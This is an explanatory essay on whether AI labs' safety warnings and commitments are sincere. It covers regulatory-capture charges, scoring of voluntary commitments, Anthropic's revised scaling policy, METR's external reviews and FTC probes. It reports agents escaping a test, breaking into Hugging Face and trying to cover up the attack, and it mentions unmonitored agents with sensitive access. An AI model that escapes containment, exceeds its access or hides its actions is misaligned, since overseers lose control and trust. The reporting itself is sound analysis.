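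The hacking incidents of summer 2026 are harder to dismiss as publicity. OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), an appeal to fellow sceptics on the left to take the danger seriously, outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack and tried to cover it up. Khlaaf blamed human carelessness, saying in remarks excerpted by the AI Now Institute that ordinary security engineering would have stopped the attack well before it reached Hugging Face's data. Both accounts can be true, and neither makes OpenAI look good. But calling the agents "rogue" may still help a company by making negligence sound like the arrival of a new form of intelligence.

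People with nothing to sell also give the same warning. Hanna and Bender described the 2023 extinction statement as the work of "industry leaders", but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that academics, politicians and members of civil society signed it too. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, but the list of signatories is public. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said he left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. Disinterested people can be wrong, but a sales motive doesn't explain why they agree with the labs.

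Warnings can also hurt the labs that issue them, which is some evidence that the warnings are sincere. Newton reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed banning superintelligence and temporarily pausing advanced AI development, and that Sanders justified the bill partly by citing AI leaders' admissions that they don't fully understand the technology. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. So far, the harm has been more political than financial. Anthropic still sold its shares in November, so the warnings didn't scare off enough investors to stop the sale.

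### David Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist then serving as the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", in a post quoted in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). Regulatory capture means that a company shapes rules to serve itself rather than the public. Sacks also held Anthropic "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

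He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who had described being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Clark called the attack "perplexing". The Decoder reported that he said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas and held a slightly different view in some. A week later Amodei also rejected the accusations and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance's position (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

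The charge of regulatory capture has a sound economic basis, because a large company can afford lawyers and compliance staff that a small one can't. But the charge is a rather poor fit for California's Senate Bill 53, which Anthropic backed. The law puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and most start-ups earn far less.

Anthropic's leaked federal bill gave critics stronger grounds for the charge a year later. In *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, Merchant (2026) called the bill "a bad joke, and a remarkably self-serving one". Merchant and Sacks both accuse Anthropic of shaping the law to suit itself, but Sacks blamed the company for too much state regulation, whereas the draft bill would have overridden some state regulation.

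Supporters of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have another reason for suspicion. Nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, so rules that let a government block or withdraw dangerous models are hardest on developers who give theirs away. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, could gain from such rules. This helps explain why open-source advocates joined some ethics critics in signing *The MisAnthropic Statement*. But the fact that a dangerous model can't be recalled is also a good reason for caution before releasing one. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to examine its argument closely, not proof that it's wrong.

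### The same act as evidence for opposite charges

Ethics critics and opponents such as Sacks say the labs exaggerate the danger. Safety advocates say the danger is real and the labs' response inadequate. Each side can use the same events:

| Event | As evidence of exaggeration | As evidence of an inadequate response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | The announcement is marketing that outsiders can't check | Anthropic can still use the model to speed up its own research |
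| Anthropic drops its pause commitments | A marketing veneer has stopped being useful | Anthropic has given up a protection against a real danger |
| Anthropic's staff warn of extinction | The warning advertises the product's power | The company is racing ahead despite knowing the risk |
| Anthropic drafts a federal bill | A company is using fear to write its own rules | The bill is too weak to stop a dangerous release |

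Khlaaf described the first two events as announcements that Anthropic was "open for business", even though one was an act of restraint and the other a retreat from it. We learn little about either event from an explanation that fits both equally well. Safety advocates can make the same mistake if they treat a lab's warnings as proof of recklessness and its silence as proof of concealment.

Some critics combine arguments from both sides. The computer scientist Cal Newport doubts that systems built on language models can become superintelligent. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he nevertheless took the warnings from Anthropic's staff as an admission of recklessness, and urged the labs to stop building agents that run for days with hacking tools and no supervision. He thought stopping would lose them almost no projected revenue, and guessed that a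 quasi-religious belief in superintelligence was driving them. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the idea that the warnings are a sales pitch, since he is accusing the companies of acting against their commercial interest.

These critics all distrust companies that set their own standards and then judge whether they have met them. Khlaaf argued in *Nature* in September 2026 that AI companies should face independent oversight and meaningful penalties, as airlines and banks do. That same month, eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026) reported that the biggest AI companies were working on their own standards body. Sacks is also suspicious of Anthropic's motives, but he complained about too much regulation.

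Safety advocates and ethics critics also have practical reasons to cooperate, because present and catastrophic harms can share causes. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argued that the social and political damage AI already does could worsen other threats to humanity's survival. Remedies can overlap too. In the Hugging Face attack, tighter security would have protected a company from an ordinary crime, and it would also make it harder for a more capable system to escape.

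## Whether the labs have kept their public safety promises

Outsiders have tried to check whether the labs have kept their promises, mostly by reading what the labs publish. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the sixteen companies that had signed the White House commitments by July 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

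The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13%. The companies did worst at protecting unreleased model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on that measure.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise, so the company may still have kept it. This matters most for the security of model weights, because a company has good reason to keep its defences against theft secret. Some signatories also build few models of their own and have little to protect. A high score doesn't show that the promise changed anything, since a company might have done the same work without it. Wang and colleagues mainly blamed the design of the commitments, which were often vague and came with no monitoring system.

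In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%, so impossible demands don't fully explain the low scores. The companies generally failed to quantify the risk they would accept, which Khlaaf and West also criticize. However, SaferAI assessed written frameworks, so a company that manages risk carefully could still score poorly if its document lacked detail.

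### The Seoul deadline and Gemini 2.5 Pro

The sixteen companies that signed the Seoul pledges in May 2024 had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. Several published in the last few days before the deadline. xAI produced only a draft in time, said it would finish within three months, and took until August. METR's December 2025 list of twelve companies with frameworks included ten of the original sixteen. IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi were missing.

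Google met the deadline, but critics soon accused it of breaking the pledge in another way. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and published a short document on the model's safety about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of violating its Seoul commitments. Google had called the first release experimental. It told *Time* that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

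Under the Seoul text, companies should be open about how they carry out the pledge, but there is no deadline for documenting each model, so it is arguable whether Google broke the pledge. Google's excuse was still weak, because members of the public were already using the experimental version.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's RSP is a better test because the company made an unusually clear promise and later withdrew it. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with stricter safeguards than the last. It promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't meet the safeguards for the next level. In a footnote, it ruled out the excuse that competitors' models were just as dangerous.

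Anthropic advertised this promise. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government's call for such policies, it said it was adopting the RSP unilaterally and called the pause "perhaps the most notable aspect". As late as May 2025, version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of causing catastrophe without adequate safeguards.

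Anthropic widened the exceptions to its promise over time, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research centre GovAI. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, the company could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

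Anthropic made other revisions at convenient moments. It had promised to define the tests for the fourth safety level before it trained models that needed the third, but it dropped that promise in March 2025. On 14 May it narrowed the range of insiders its third-level security had to stop, and it switched on the third-level safeguards that month. Anthropic argued that dangerous abilities don't develop in distinct levels and that the few insiders able to steal a model barely affected the risk. Both arguments are reasonable, but they would also appeal to a company under commercial pressure.

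Anthropic did follow much of the policy. In May 2025 it activated safeguards that included filters to block dangerous requests about biological and chemical weapons. In its public log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admits to small lapses under the first version, including tests that finished three days late and tests that left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

### What version 3.0 took out and put in

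On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed the general promise to pause. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but moved stronger ones, including security that could resist most state-backed thieves, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It said it couldn't commit to following them on its own. It also dropped a requirement that, once a model could do the work of a junior researcher, the company publish a case that it had made the risks acceptable.

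The new version added three things:

- **A Frontier Safety Roadmap.** This sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says it will grade its own progress, but that the goals are not "hard commitments".
- **Risk Reports.** Every three to six months, the company must assess the overall danger from its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify it.
- **External review.** Outsiders must review a Risk Report if it covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out too much for a reader to judge its conclusions. A highly capable model was one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

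Anthropic now promises to delay in only two situations, both involving highly capable models. If it clearly leads, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses the lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are as good. The policy requires no delay in a close race where even one competitor lacks strong safeguards, which is the kind of race safety advocates fear most.

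Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, as version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records:

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Redefines the threshold for AI that automates research; states that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request external reviews and approve the reviewers |
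| 3.3 | 26 May | Narrows the threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Revises the research threshold again; guarantees unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff |

Not all of these changes favour Anthropic, since the Trust's new powers make an embarrassing review harder to avoid. But the July revision also established that Anthropic would cross the research threshold only if the overall pace of progress rose dramatically, even if AI was already making progress much faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which had proved hard to define.

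### A broken promise or an honest correction?

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite when it announced version 3.0. Tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so crossing one didn't persuade anybody else to act. Governments had shifted their focus to competitiveness and growth. The company also might not be able to achieve the safeguards for more capable models alone. It argued that if it paused while careless competitors carried on, those competitors would set the pace and the world could be less safe.

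Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been "easy to get the impression" that the company was binding itself irrevocably. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

Critics say Anthropic's staff encouraged that impression. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reproduces an old exchange in which Evan Hubinger told a doubter that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. He argued that senior employees had benefited greatly from this impression because it made working at Anthropic socially acceptable and reduced pressure from critics. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that they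 would never change.

Neither Habryka nor Mowshowitz thought Anthropic should have paused just to keep its word. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought the company was right to abandon it, but he wanted people to hold Anthropic responsible for the promise. Mowshowitz preferred an open retreat to a silent one later. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the company had misjudged how governments and competitors would behave, and that the new commitments still mattered.

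Williams and Freund were more sympathetic to Anthropic at the outset but reached a similar judgement. Their first reaction was "rather negative", partly because a pause would have been a credible alarm and a worrying report isn't. They became more favourable because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and because the old policy rewarded the company for not admitting that a model had crossed a threshold. They valued the Risk Reports but noted that Anthropic still mostly evaluates its own work. They also thought that a company blaming a collective problem should push harder for regulation.

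The evidence suggests that Anthropic more likely oversold its promise to pause than lied about it. The policy allowed revisions from the start, but Anthropic promoted the pause and didn't correct people who read it as a firm commitment while that reading was useful to the company. People who took jobs or softened their criticism because of the promise have a fair complaint, even if withdrawing it was sensible.

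OpenAI's April 2025 framework similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first announce the change and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, no longer requires a competitor to go first.

### What outside evaluators found

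External review lets outsiders check what Anthropic says about itself. METR had already been conducting such reviews as a pilot. In May, METR (2026) judged that the first Risk Report hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about the danger of AI automating research.

The next report, in August, raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed for METR that the risk was probably low, but mainly because they thought the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left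 out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This supports part of the safetywashing charge, because the public saw a more reassuring picture of the monitoring than METR did. It also undercuts the idea that Anthropic's safety effort is only for show. The company gave METR its internal report before its policy required any review, and it did not use its power to veto or redact the criticism. The public report also included problems that a company interested only in appearances would have left out. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it disclosed a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources, and a production training run that had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour.

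The review was light and based only on the internal report. In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, with company equipment and desks in its offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and report their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto those conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require METR to redact sensitive information.

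The first results came out on 5 November. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and describe the important gaps. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That reason is both commercial and safety-related, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

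The redactions matter because the disputed conclusion was close. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared the two versions of the August report. The public version said AI had not yet sped up Anthropic's progress "by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two but added that it "seems plausible" the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate but expressed more certainty than the private version did.

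### Safety claims as consumer claims

American authorities have begun to ask whether safety statements can break the law. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic said the inquiry could be costly and force changes to its models. State lawsuits filed against OpenAI in October also treat its safety statements as potentially deceptive.

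The commission is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices. Under its long-standing test, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The company doesn't have to intend to mislead them, so an executive who sincerely overestimates its safeguards could still be responsible for a deceptive claim. The commission has also treated broken privacy promises as deception, which gives it a model for dealing with broken safety promises.

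Vague safety claims would be harder to challenge legally than specific ones. A court may see "we take safety seriously" as ordinary boasting, while "we tested this model before release" is either true or false. Promises such as those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) are even harder to classify, because Anthropic reserved the right to change them and few customers have read them. Even after issuing a subpoena or filing a lawsuit, the authorities still have to prove that a lab made a misleading claim and that it mattered to the people who used its products.
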